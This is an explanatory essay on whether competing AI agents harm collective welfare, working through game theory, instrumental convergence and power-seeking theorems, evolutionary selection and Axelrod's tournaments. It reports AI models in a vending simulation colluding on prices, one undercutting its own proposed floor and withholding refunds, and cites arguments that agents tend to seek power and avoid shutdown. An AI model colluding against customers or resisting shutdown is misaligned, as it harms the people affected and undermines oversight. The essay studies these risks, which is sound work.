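# Do AI systems that compete for resources win at the expense of collective welfare?

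## What accumulating, winning and collective welfare mean

Vending-Bench Arena is a simulated market, created by the company Andon Labs, in which several AI models each run a vending machine. Futurism reports that the machines are all at the same location. The models buy stock, set prices and deal with customers, and Andon Labs judges them by the money they hold after a simulated year. Those rules leave open what counts as winning or as harm.

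Sources describe the models' goal differently. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), each model's mission was to make more money than the other models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes winning as maximising the money balance over time, and Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* defines the single-player score as the balance at the end of the year. A model that finished with $8,000 against a rival's $9,000 would have a good score but would have failed its mission to make more than the others. The word "harm" is just as loose, since it could refer to a rival losing sales or a customer never getting a refund.

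The wider subject has the same ambiguities. It covers both AI systems that compete for resources and the companies and states that compete to build them. Three questions need separate answers: what an agent's makers or users have told or trained it to maximise, which strategy wins under that objective, and who gains or loses from the result.

### The basic terms, and one game

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. An agent is anything that has goals and acts on them, such as a person, a firm or a program. Most AI agents in the research are either reinforcement learning (RL) agents, which learn their behaviour by training on a numerical reward, or LLM agents, which are large language models that act over many steps through tools or messages. A strategy is an agent's plan for what to do in each possible situation. A payoff is a number that measures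 how well an agent does, and an absolute payoff is the agent's own total, regardless of what others get. The win condition is the rule that determines the winner, such as highest total, largest margin, first to finish or survival.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents, A and B, choose whether to cooperate or defect at the same time and without a binding agreement. Each cell below lists A's payoff first.

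| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A gets more by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both defect and each gets 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium, although it would give each agent 3.

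A game with this structure is a social dilemma, in which each agent gains by making a choice that leaves all of them worse off if they all make it. This happens because the other agent loses more than the defector gains. If B cooperates, A gains 2 by defecting and B loses 3; if B defects, A gains 1 by defecting and B loses 4. Economists call such a loss an externality, an effect on someone other than the one who chooses. No agent has to be malicious or mistaken for this to happen. *Collective Action Problems*, a section of an AI safety textbook, concludes that making each AI system reliable on its own does not remove all the risks from AI, because agents that rationally follow their own interest can still produce outcomes that none of them wants.

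The prisoner's dilemma is also a general-sum game, meaning that the agents' total payoff depends on what they do. The total is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs always add up to the same amount, so one agent's gain is always another's loss. Two shops dividing a fixed number of customers at a fixed price are playing something close to a zero-sum game. This is no longer true if the shops can change the price or drive customers away, because their combined revenue can then change.

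### More, more than the others, or enough for something else

An agent may seek as many resources as it can get, regardless of what the other agent gets. It then ranks its possible results in the table as 5, 3, 1 and 0. It defects only because defecting adds to its own total, so it would cooperate if offered 6 to do so, even if the other agent then got 10.

An agent that seeks more than the others cares about the gap between its payoff and theirs instead. A result of 5 to 0 gives it a lead of 5, while 3 to 3 and 1 to 1 both give it no lead, so it gains nothing from moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. When both agents count only the gap, their scores add up to zero in every cell, so they are playing a zero-sum game over resources that are not zero-sum. The two attitudes are the ends of a scale. The relative payoff captures this scale as an agent's own payoff minus a weighted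 average of the others' payoffs.

Other agents use resources as a means to an end. Suppose each agent needs 3 units to finish some task and has no use for a fourth. Each agent then finishes the task if the other cooperates and fails if the other defects, whatever it does itself. Defecting no longer gains it anything, so mutual cooperation is now a Nash equilibrium, but so is every other combination of moves.

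It is often impossible to identify which of these objectives an agent has from its moves alone. In the table above, an agent that seeks the highest total for itself and one that seeks a lead over its rival both defect. Their moves can differ in a game where an agent can pay to make its rival poorer. The agent that seeks a lead might pay, but the one that seeks only its own total has no reason to unless it gains sales or territory from the rival's loss.

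### Why agents with different goals may all seek resources

According to a well-known argument, almost any goal makes resources worth having. Omohundro (2008) considered a system that looks ahead and takes the actions it believes most likely to meet its goals. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) applies this argument to a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks even though its goal is harmless. It also has a reason to hurry, since whoever gets a resource first can keep others from using it. An agent may therefore act against its rivals even if it doesn't value being ahead of them.

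Bostrom's (2012) instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that some intermediate aims, including acquiring resources, raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even an agent with a limited goal may keep acquiring resources. An agent that had to make 32 paperclips could keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, as long as checking didn't sacrifice anything it valued. This qualifies the example of the agent that needs only 3 units, which held because 3 units made success certain. But Bostrom's clearest cases concern a single superintelligent system without serious rivals. He allows that investing in more resources may not be worthwhile for agents competing with others of similar power, and that strategic considerations complicate the thesis in ways nobody yet fully understands,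 so the argument is least developed for competition among several comparable systems.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into mathematics. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

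where R(*s*) is the reward for being in the state now, V\*(*s*) is the best total the agent can achieve from there, γ (between 0 and 1) sets how much later rewards count, and E averages over many possible reward functions. In words, power is how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over the goals it might have. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A position from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

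The proof then takes a reward function that makes shutdown the best choice and swaps its rewards among the states. If one branch of the environment contains a copy of everything the other offers, plus more, at least as many of the rearranged functions favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. In this sense, "most" goals make it optimal to keep options open and, often, to avoid shutdown.

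Turner and colleagues prove results about optimal policies in finite models, not about the policies that training produces. They conjecture that optimal policies would accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but say they do not yet formally understand when or why power-seeking disempowers others. A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), does not require optimality and covers any decision-making that depends on the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains that the prediction still applies to trained systems only insofar as their learned policies optimise the reward they were trained on.

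Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent need not pursue something just because it would serve its goals. Money would serve many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. He also objects to counting how many reward functions favour an act. If a modeller replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, the same theorem makes entering that network optimal for most reward functions, though little of substance has changed. And we cannot tell how a given agent, with its own values, will behave from the number of rearrangements of a reward function that favour an act. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to test the instrumental convergence thesis. It finds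 that even agents with randomly chosen desires have some narrower tendencies, including biases towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave less to chance.

These objections seem to me-

As they stand, Thorstad's arguments seem to count most against the claim that AI systems would seize power at any cost. They count less against the milder claim that matters for competition, that agents with ordinary goals will often try to get more. Thorstad grants that most people sometimes pursue money.

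### Where an AI agent's objective comes from

Some objectives come from a reward in training. An RL agent repeats whatever earned it reward, and the reward may only approximate what its designers wanted. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Even a sound reward can teach the wrong goal. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it collected them as an end in itself and ignored the chests.

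An LLM agent usually gets its immediate objective from a prompt, which might tell it to earn more than the other shops. Its earlier training still affects how it pursues that objective. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less than earlier Claude models on the same family of tests, and also earned less. Thorstad expects language models to read instructions sensibly. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, it refused. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of how it will act during a long task. TechRepublic reports that, in the vending simulation, Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could break the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar coordination.

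Selection among many agents can have the same effect as a stated objective. If firms keep and copy the agents that bring in the most money, agents that accumulate will become common regardless of their prompts.

### Whose welfare counts

Collective welfare is the sum of payoffs over a stated group, and the choice of group can reverse the conclusion about whether a win came at its expense. For example, Reece (2026), recapping TechCrunch's account of the vending simulation, describes models that were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

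Suppose ten customers each want one bottle. Six value it at $3.00 and four at $2.00 (these demand figures are invented). The customers' gain is what a bottle is worth to them minus what they pay.

| Price | Bottles sold | Sellers' profit | Customers' gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.60 | 10 | $1.00 | $10.00 | $11.00 |
| $2.15 | 6 | $3.90 | $5.10 | $9.00 |

The price floor nearly quadruples welfare if we count only the sellers, but lowers it by $2.00 if we count customers too. Six customers pay a higher price, which moves money from them to the sellers without changing the total. The total falls because four other customers no longer buy a drink that was worth 50 cents more to each of them than it cost to supply.

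For the sellers, keeping to the price floor is the cooperative move in a prisoner's dilemma, and undercutting it is defection. But their cooperation is collusion that raises profits at customers' expense, and customers benefit when a seller breaks the agreement, though only by a cent a bottle. Whether cooperation among AI agents is desirable therefore depends on who is outside the agreement and how it affects them.

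A sum also hides transfers within the group. TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six runs of the competition, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. When a seller withholds a refund it owes, the combined total for sellers and customers doesn't change, because the seller keeps what the customer loses. That harm is visible only when the payoffs of sellers and customers are counted separately.

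## How valuing a lead over others changes the best strategy

For agent *i* in a group of *n* agents, the relative payoff has this formula:

relative payoff = π*ᵢ* − λ × (sum of the other agents' payoffs) / (*n* − 1)

where π*ᵢ* is the agent's absolute payoff and λ, the rivalry weight, is the weight on the others' average. At λ = 0 the agent is indifferent to what the others get. At λ = 1 it cares only about the difference between its own payoff and their average. A negative λ describes an agent that wants the others to do well. Economists use the same formula for firms: in a four-firm example in *On the relation between Sion's minimax theorem and existence of Nash equilibrium* (2018), each firm maximises its own profit minus a third of its three rivals' combined profit, which is the case λ = 1.

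Under the formula with two agents, hurting a rival raises an agent's relative payoff if λ*d* is greater than *c*, where *c* is the agent's own loss and *d* is the rival's. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, defecting against a cooperator raises the defector's payoff by 2 and lowers the other's by 3, so the defector's relative payoff rises by 2 + 3λ. There λ only strengthens an existing incentive to defect, but it changes behaviour in games where hurting the rival also lowers the agent's own payoff.

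With two agents and λ = 1, every game becomes zero-sum, as the prisoner's dilemma did, because A's relative payoff, π*ᴬ* − π*ᴮ*, is always the negative of B's. The two agents can never both prefer one outcome to another, so they have nothing to bargain over, even if an agreement would double each agent's own payoff.

But if the total is fixed, λ doesn't change the best strategy. Suppose A and B divide 100 units. B gets whatever A doesn't, so A's relative payoff is (1 + λ)π*ᴬ* − 100λ, which is highest when π*ᴬ* is highest. Rivalry therefore matters only when the agents' choices can change the total, which is also when those choices can affect collective welfare.

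### A stag hunt

In a stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both choose stag, they catch it and each gets 4. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who chooses stag alone gets nothing.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

At λ = 0, the game has two Nash equilibria in which neither hunter randomizes: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. Neither hunter wants to leave a joint stag hunt, because switching to hare would lower their payoff from 4 to 3.

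If both hunters have a rivalry weight λ, A's relative payoff from a joint stag hunt is 4 − 4λ. If A switches to hare, A gets 3 and B gets 0, so A's relative payoff is 3. Switching lowers A's own payoff by 1 and B's by 4, so it is better for A when λ exceeds 1/4. Joint stag hunting is then no longer an equilibrium, and hare is the better choice whatever the other hunter does.

As long as λ is below 1, though, both hunters still prefer hunting stag together (4 − 4λ each) to both hunting hare (3 − 3λ each). A moderate rivalry weight therefore turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma even by the hunters' own relative standard, because they both end up hunting hare.

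When λ is below 1/4, hunting the stag together is still an equilibrium, but it requires more trust as λ rises. A hunter with λ = 0 should go for the stag if it thinks the other will do so with a probability above 75%. At λ = 0.2, the required probability is almost 94%, because a hunter who goes for the stag alone catches nothing and also falls behind the other hunter, who catches a hare.

### The same numbers as a fishery and as a market

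Suppose two agents, A and B, each choose a quantity, and each earns its quantity times (120 minus the total quantity). If both choose 30, each earns 30 × 60 = 1,800. Their combined 3,600 is the most they can earn together.

This isn't an equilibrium at λ = 0, because if B stays at 30, A can increase its earnings to 2,025 by choosing 45. At the Nash equilibrium, each chooses 40, for a total of 80 and combined earnings of 3,200.

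At λ = 1, A maximises its earnings minus B's, which is (*a* − *b*)(120 − *a* − *b*) for quantities *a* and *b*. This expands to (120*a* − *a*²) − (120*b* − *b*²). A controls only the first bracket, which is largest at *a* = 60, so A chooses 60 whatever B does. B does the same, which brings the total to 120, so both earn nothing.

For intermediate rivalry weights λ, each agent's equilibrium quantity is 120/(3 − λ). The table also shows what buyers gain if the quantities are goods for sale.

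| | Total quantity | Combined earnings | Buyers' gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum for the two agents | 60 | 3,600 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| Nash equilibrium, λ = 0 | 80 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| λ = 1/2 | 96 | 2,304 | 4,608 | 6,912 |
| λ = 1 | 120 | 0 | 7,200 | 7,200 |

Suppose first that the agents are fleets on a shared fishing ground and the quantities are boats. The ground is a common-pool resource, meaning a limited resource open to several users, where what one takes is lost to the rest. Each extra boat lowers the catch of all the others, and at 120 boats no boat earns anything. If the two fleets sell abroad at a fixed price, local buyers gain nothing, so the fleets make up the whole group. Their rivalry then reduces collective welfare from 3,200 to zero.

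Suppose instead that the agents sell identical goods that cost nothing to make, and that the market price is 120 minus the total quantity they sell. The price falls from 40 to 0. The sellers still lose everything they earned, but buyers gain more than the sellers lose, so the combined welfare of sellers and buyers rises from 6,400 to 7,200, the most this market can produce. The agents, their objective and their choices are the same as in the fishery. The only difference is that collective welfare now includes the buyers.

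The market result, in which the price falls all the way to cost, depends on the goods being identical and on sellers staying in business with zero profit. If the goods are differentiated, sellers that maximise relative profit don't generally reach the competitive price. Buyers also care about more than price. Matsumura, Matsushima and Cato (2009) modelled two firms that also choose how much to spend on research and development, and found that spending was high when the firms were strongly altruistic or strongly spiteful and low in between. A moderate increase in rivalry could therefore lower prices but slow innovation.

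Suppose only A is a relative maximiser, while B maximises its own earnings. A chooses 60, and B's best reply is 30, so the total is 90. A earns 1,800 and B earns 900.

| | B maximises its own earnings | B maximises its lead |
|---|---|---|
| A maximises its own earnings | 1,600, 1,600 | 900, 1,800 |
| A maximises its lead | 1,800, 900 | 0, 0 |

A earns more in absolute terms than it would have by trying to maximise its earnings. B can see that A is committed to producing 60 regardless, so B produces less. An owner who cares only about money might therefore still build an agent that values a lead. But if both owners do this, both earn nothing, and an owner who knows that the rival agent has λ = 1 would earn more with an agent that responds by producing less. The advantage also depends on the other agent adapting. If B kept producing 40, A would earn 1,200 by choosing 60, less than the 1,600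 it could have earned.

In all of these cases the agents meet once. Agents that meet repeatedly can punish each other for breaking an agreement, but rivalry seems to weaken their agreements too. According to an abstract that Sokol posted, Matsumura and Matsushima find that collusion becomes less stable as firms put more weight on relative performance.

### Spite against one rival and harm to all of them

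With many agents, hurting a single rival does little for an agent's relative payoff. If an agent at λ = 1 lowers the payoff of one of its *n* − 1 rivals by *d*, the rivals' average payoff falls by only *d*/(*n* − 1). The agent's relative payoff rises by the same amount, minus whatever the agent loses by attacking.

Suppose an attack lowers the attacker's payoff by 2 and the victim's by 10. With one rival, the attacker's relative payoff (its own payoff minus its rivals' average) rises by 8. With five rivals it doesn't change, because the attacker's payoff and the rivals' average both fall by 2. With ten rivals it falls by 1.

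The other rivals also benefit without paying. Among three agents, the attacker's relative payoff rises by 3, while the agent that stayed out of the fight sees its own rise by 6, since both of the others are now poorer. Each agent would rather leave the attack to someone else. (A win condition that singles out one rival, for instance the current leader, would change this.)

Dilution doesn't apply to acts that hurt all rivals at once, such as flooding a market or overfishing. If each rival loses *d*, their average falls by *d*, however many there are. With four sellers in the example above, the Nash quantity is 24 each. A seller that adds one unit lowers its own payoff by 1 and each rival's by 24, so at λ = 1 its relative payoff rises by 23. Relative maximisers keep expanding until the total reaches 120, regardless of how many sellers there are.

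Rivalry does matter less in this example as the number of agents grows, but for a different reason. Agents that care only about their own earnings come closer to ruining the fishery even without rivalry, so it can do less additional damage. The Nash total at λ = 0 is 80 with two agents, 96 with four and 108 with nine. Guse, Hehenkamp and Possajennikov (2008), in *On the Equivalence of Nash and Evolutionary Equilibrium in Finite Populations*, give general conditions under which absolute and relative maximising lead to the same equilibrium. These conditions generalise two familiar cases, a constant total and agents too small to affect one another.

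### Why selection can favour a lead

So far λ has been part of what an agent wants. But if the selection process compares agents with one another, even agents that don't value a lead can come to behave as if they did.

In evolutionary game theory, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone has adopted it, a rare mutant that plays something else can't spread. The biologist John Maynard Smith's standard definition assumes an infinite population. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended it to finite populations.

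The quantity example shows why population size matters. When two firms each produce 40, both earn 1,600. If one of them, the mutant, moves to 41, it earns 1,599 and its rival earns 1,560, so it loses 1 but ends up 39 ahead. In a huge population of such pairs, almost all the other firms would still earn 1,600, so the mutant would be slightly below average and would die out. In a population of two, the mutant would be above average because the only other firm is the rival it hurt.

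The quantity that resists invasion here is 60. If one firm stays at 60 and the other cuts back to 50, the price is 10, and the second firm earns 500 while the first earns 600. No other quantity lets a firm earn more than a rival that stays at 60. A relative maximiser would also choose 60, but neither firm needs to consider its rival for 60 to resist invasion.

*Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) shows that when firms have market power, those that maximise profit are not generally the most likely to survive. A firm that gives up some profit lowers its own chance of survival, but if this harms its profit-maximising competitors more, it is more likely to survive than they are. Schaffer used this result to challenge the economist Milton Friedman's conjecture that profit maximisation is a good summary of what firms need to do to survive.

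The argument depends on how selection works. If the market eliminates whichever firm earns less, the mutant survives by raising its output from 40 to 41. If every firm that earns at least 1,500 survives, both firms survive either way, and the mutant has given up 1 in profit without improving its chance of survival. Schaffer's result applies when firms compete for a limited number of places. It gives no reason to expect spite where every firm that covers its costs can survive.

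Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied Schaffer's concept to small groups of players, such as neighbouring countries, which can either accept a peaceful division of resources or fight. They found that evolutionarily stable preferences lead players to reject some peaceful divisions that they would accept in a Nash equilibrium. In an invented example, peace gives each country 5, while war leaves the stronger one with 4 on average and the weaker one with 2. A country that cares only about its own payoff keeps the peace, but the stronger country prefers war once λ exceeds 1/3.

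### Imitating the most successful

Imitation can have the same effect within the lifetime of a single firm. *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) studies firms that copy whichever firm made the highest profit in the last period and occasionally make a mistake. As mistakes become rare, such firms spend almost all their time at the competitive outcome, where price equals cost.

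Suppose again that two firms each produce 40, and one raises its output to 45 by mistake. The price drops to 35, and the firm producing 45 earns 1,575 while the other earns 1,400. The second firm sees that 45 did better and copies it, after which both earn 1,350. If one firm then mistakenly produces 50, it earns 1,250 while its rival earns 1,125, and the rival copies that too. Mistakes in the other direction don't spread, because a firm that produces less earns less than its rival and goes back up. As long as the price is above cost, the firm that produces the most has the highest profit, so output rises until both firms produce 60 and earn nothing.

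Each firm in this process is trying to earn more, not to beat its rivals. It uses its rivals' results as a guide, but they are misleading because the most profitable firm got ahead by pushing everyone's profits down. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extended the result to a wider class of games that includes contests in which agents spend resources to win a prize, and common-pool resources, so imitation can ruin the fishery too.

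Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997) tested this in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* with 120 people in Berlin. Each market had four sellers who chose quantities for 40 periods. The price was 100 minus the total quantity, and each unit cost 1 to make. Joint profit was highest at a total of 49.5, the Nash total was 79.2 and the competitive total was 99. In each period after the first, each seller had a two-in-three chance of being allowed to change its quantity. The experimenters paid sellers for their own total profit, with nothing extra for beating the others, and varied what the sellers knew.

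| Knowledge of demand and costs | Each rival's quantity and profit visible? | Average total quantity, last 20 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | No | 82.56 |
| Complete | Yes | 91.60 |
| Partial | Yes | 96.43 |
| None | No | 93.55 |
| None | Yes | 138.85 |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because the sellers in both understood the market equally well. Seeing what each rival produced and earned raised the average total quantity from near the Nash level to well above it. At those average quantities, the four sellers' combined profit per period would be about 1,357 without that information and 678 with it. The difference in quantities was statistically significant, as it was between the last two rows. The sellers in the last row lost money in almost every period, and Huck and colleagues suspected that some of them hadn't understood the situation, so that row is weak evidence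 about imitation.

Only some people imitated the best performer. Huck and colleagues found a statistically significant tendency to imitate in 6 of the 24 sellers who had complete information and could see their rivals' results, while 16 adjusted at least partly towards the quantity that would have earned them the most. A few imitators may have been enough to make the whole market more competitive. Some sellers also tried to cooperate by producing about 12 units, but gave up after others exploited this.

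Two unusual sellers made rivals cut back by committing to a high output, but only one profited from it. She periodically raised her output to 100, waited for the others to cut back, and then made almost monopoly profits. The other seller, in a group that the experimenters excluded as an outlier, chose 99 or 100 in 18 of the last 20 periods, and two rivals gave up and produced nothing for the last 17. But a seller who produces 100 drives the price to zero and loses 1 on every unit, so this seller did worse than the two who had given up.

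Later experiments mostly support the basic finding. In *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition* (2000), Huck, Normann and Oechssler again found that markets were more competitive when firms saw individual rivals' actions and profits than when they saw only averages. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues showed that Vega-Redondo's theorem can fail when firms' costs differ slightly, because the firms can then spend part of the long run at any outcome in which they all choose the same quantity. Participants in their experiment still stayed close to the competitive outcome.

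It is less clear whether this lasts. Friedman, Huck and colleagues found that people imitated at first and were competitive after 50 periods, but drifted into collusion over a much longer run. But when Oechssler, Roomets and Roth later ran markets of four for 1,200 periods, the markets stayed competitive.

### Do people want a lead for its own sake?

The sellers in these experiments may have imitated their rivals because they wanted money. A better test is a game in which getting ahead always costs a player money and players can learn nothing from a rival's success. Alvin Scodel, J. Sayer Minas and colleagues ran such games between 1959 and 1962, and *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* (2026) revisits their results. The payoffs in the game they called H4 were as follows:

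| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting lowers a player's own payoff by 1, whatever the other player does, and lowers the other's by 3. A player should therefore always cooperate if the rivalry weight λ is 0, and defect if it exceeds 1/3. At least one player defected in 72% of plays. If the two players chose independently and were equally likely to defect, each defected almost half the time. Minas and his co-authors concluded that their subjects were driven largely by "maximization-of-difference".

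Some of the defectors may have been confused. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* points out that laboratories at the time didn't routinely check whether subjects understood the payoffs or were paying attention. The 72% rate is therefore weak evidence of how many people have a λ above 1/3, though it suggests that a payoff table in which cooperation is clearly best isn't enough to make people cooperate.

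It is also unclear whether the defectors wanted to be ahead or feared falling behind. *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* models the second motive by subtracting α times the gap from a player's payoff, but only when the player is behind. A player with this motive always does best to cooperate with a cooperator, because that brings 4 instead of 3 and leaves nobody behind. Such a player defects only if α is above 1/2 and they expect to meet enough defectors; at α = 1, that means more than half of the other players. A player who wants the lead, with λ above 1/3, defects even when the other side is certain to cooperate. Assurance that the other side will cooperate could therefore bring the fearful player back to cooperation, but not the player who wants the lead.

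## Winning by total, by margin or by first prize

Two agents can assure each other more easily when they meet repeatedly, because each can base its next move on the other's last one. Suppose A and B repeatedly play the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and neither knows which round will be the last. Each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Whether this threat keeps both cooperating depends on how much they value later rounds and whether they want a high total or a lead over the other.

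### When a threat of retaliation works

Let δ be the weight that an agent puts on the next round compared with the current one. It could reflect impatience, or the chance that there will be a next round. For an agent with rivalry weight λ, a round of mutual cooperation is worth 3 − 3λ and a round of mutual defection is worth 1 − λ. Defecting against a cooperator is worth 5, since the other agent gets nothing.

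If A defects now, it gains 5 − (3 − 3λ), or 2 + 3λ, in this round. In every later round it gets 1 − λ instead of 3 − 3λ, a loss of 2 − 2λ. The weights on the later rounds (δ, δ², δ³ and so on) add up to δ/(1 − δ). A therefore does best to keep cooperating if

(2 − 2λ) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2 + 3λ

which is the same as

δ ≥ (2 + 3λ)/(4 + λ)

If δ is the chance of another round, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average.

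| Rivalry weight λ | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Average length of such a game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 4.5 rounds |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 24.5 rounds |
| 1 | 1 | no finite length is enough |

Rivalry raises the gain from defecting and also makes the punishment milder, because the punishment hurts both agents. At λ = 1, an agent cares only about its lead, so it gains 5 by defecting and loses nothing from the punishment.

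An agent that merely dislikes falling behind is easier to deter. If it trusts the other agent to cooperate, it faces the same calculation as an agent with λ = 0 and needs a δ of only 0.5, however strong that dislike is.

The threat also works only if the players don't know which round is the last. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that mutual defection is the only equilibrium if they know how many rounds there will be. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect there. Since that will happen whatever they do in the second-to-last round, they defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain ending makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since two agents that always defect are still in equilibrium.

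### Tit for tat wins on points and loses on matches

The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested strategies for this game in two computer tournaments. For the first, in 1979, he invited 14 scientists to submit programs. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move, had the highest total score. It also won the second tournament, which had 63 programs and for which Axelrod didn't reveal the length of the matches.

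Tit for tat can't finish a match ahead of its partner because it defects only in reply to a defection. It either ties or finishes 5 points behind. In the first tournament it lost one match by 225 to 230, and both programs scored well under half of the 600 points they would each have earned by cooperating throughout. Tit for tat won the tournament because it did much better in most of its matches, scoring 595 or more against ten of its 15 opponents, counting its own copy.

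Axelrod had told contestants to maximise their total points. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, rescored the tournament by matches won, and tit for tat came last with no wins. The program with the most wins, 12, had finished in the bottom third on points. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rapoport and colleagues judged from descriptions of the programs that contestants had designed most of them to win individual matches, even though the rules didn't reward this.

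The tournament's format also affected which program won. Rapoport and colleagues used the original scores but divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the best in each group going on to a final. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit for tat won 11% of the tournaments and another program won 30%. But the eight programs that were never the first to defect won 99.7% between them. The results therefore support cooperating under a total-score rule much more strongly than they support tit for tat in particular.

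Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* by running the surviving code for the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs, and a related but more complicated program won 31%. The field was unusually cooperative. Contestants knew the results of the first tournament, and their programs cooperated 75% of the time on average. The announced chance of a match ending after any given move was 0.346%, which puts δ above 0.996. By the formula above, permanent retaliation could then deter an agent with a rivalry weight as high as 0.99.

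Tit for tat does worse when moves sometimes go wrong. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, they take turns exploiting each other, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3 until another mistake interrupts the cycle. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of flipping, cooperation fell to 65% and several programs overtook tit for tat, with the new winner cooperating slightly less than average.

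They then ran a tournament with 272 strategies, many of them trained by computer rather than written by hand. Trained strategies took most of the top places. They cooperated with one another but exploited weaker opponents. Axelrod had advised players not to be envious, but Knight and colleagues found that the leading strategies better fit different advice, including to be "a little envious". Even so, the winner cooperated in about 76% of rounds.

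In 2004 researchers held another tournament, with 223 programs, occasional random mistakes and a rule that let contestants enter more than one program. According to Rapoport and colleagues, programs that won more matches tended to score fewer total points (the correlation was −0.45). A team of colluding entries took the top places.

Collusion can help a team take first place when the organisers rank each program separately. Suppose ten of 20 programs belong to one team and can recognise each other by their opening moves. Nine of them always cooperate with the tenth, which always defects against them. If the tenth gets 5 points a round from each teammate and 3 from each of the ten outsiders, it averages 3.95, while a program that cooperates with everyone can average at most 3. Each teammate gets nothing from its match with the tenth, so the two earn 5 points a round between them instead of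 the 6 they would earn by both cooperating. The team gives up points overall to put one program first, which would hurt it if the organisers ranked teams by their average.

### Extortion

Tit for tat has to settle for a tie. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that can get both a lead and a higher total than mutual cooperation, provided the partner gives in. They called them extortionate. An extortioner with a factor of 3 makes sure that its average score exceeds 1, the payoff from mutual defection, by three times as much as its partner's does:

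extortioner's score − 1 = 3 × (partner's score − 1)

To do this, it needs to remember only the previous round. In one version, it chooses its next move with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Extortioner's payoff above 1, minus 3 × partner's payoff above 1 | Chance that extortioner cooperates next | Change in its cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 22/26 | −4/26 |
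| Only the partner defected | −1 − 12 = −13 | 13/26 | −13/26 |
| Only the extortioner defected | 4 + 3 = 7 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The change in cooperation is the extortioner's chance of cooperating next minus what it just did, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. It is always 1/26 of the payoff expression beside it. Since the extortioner's rate of cooperation stays between 0 and 1, these changes average out to zero in a long game, so the payoff expression must also average zero, which gives the equation above. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, 2012) gives a general proof along these lines. The proof holds however the partner plays, so even a clever partner or one with a longer memory can't escape the equation.

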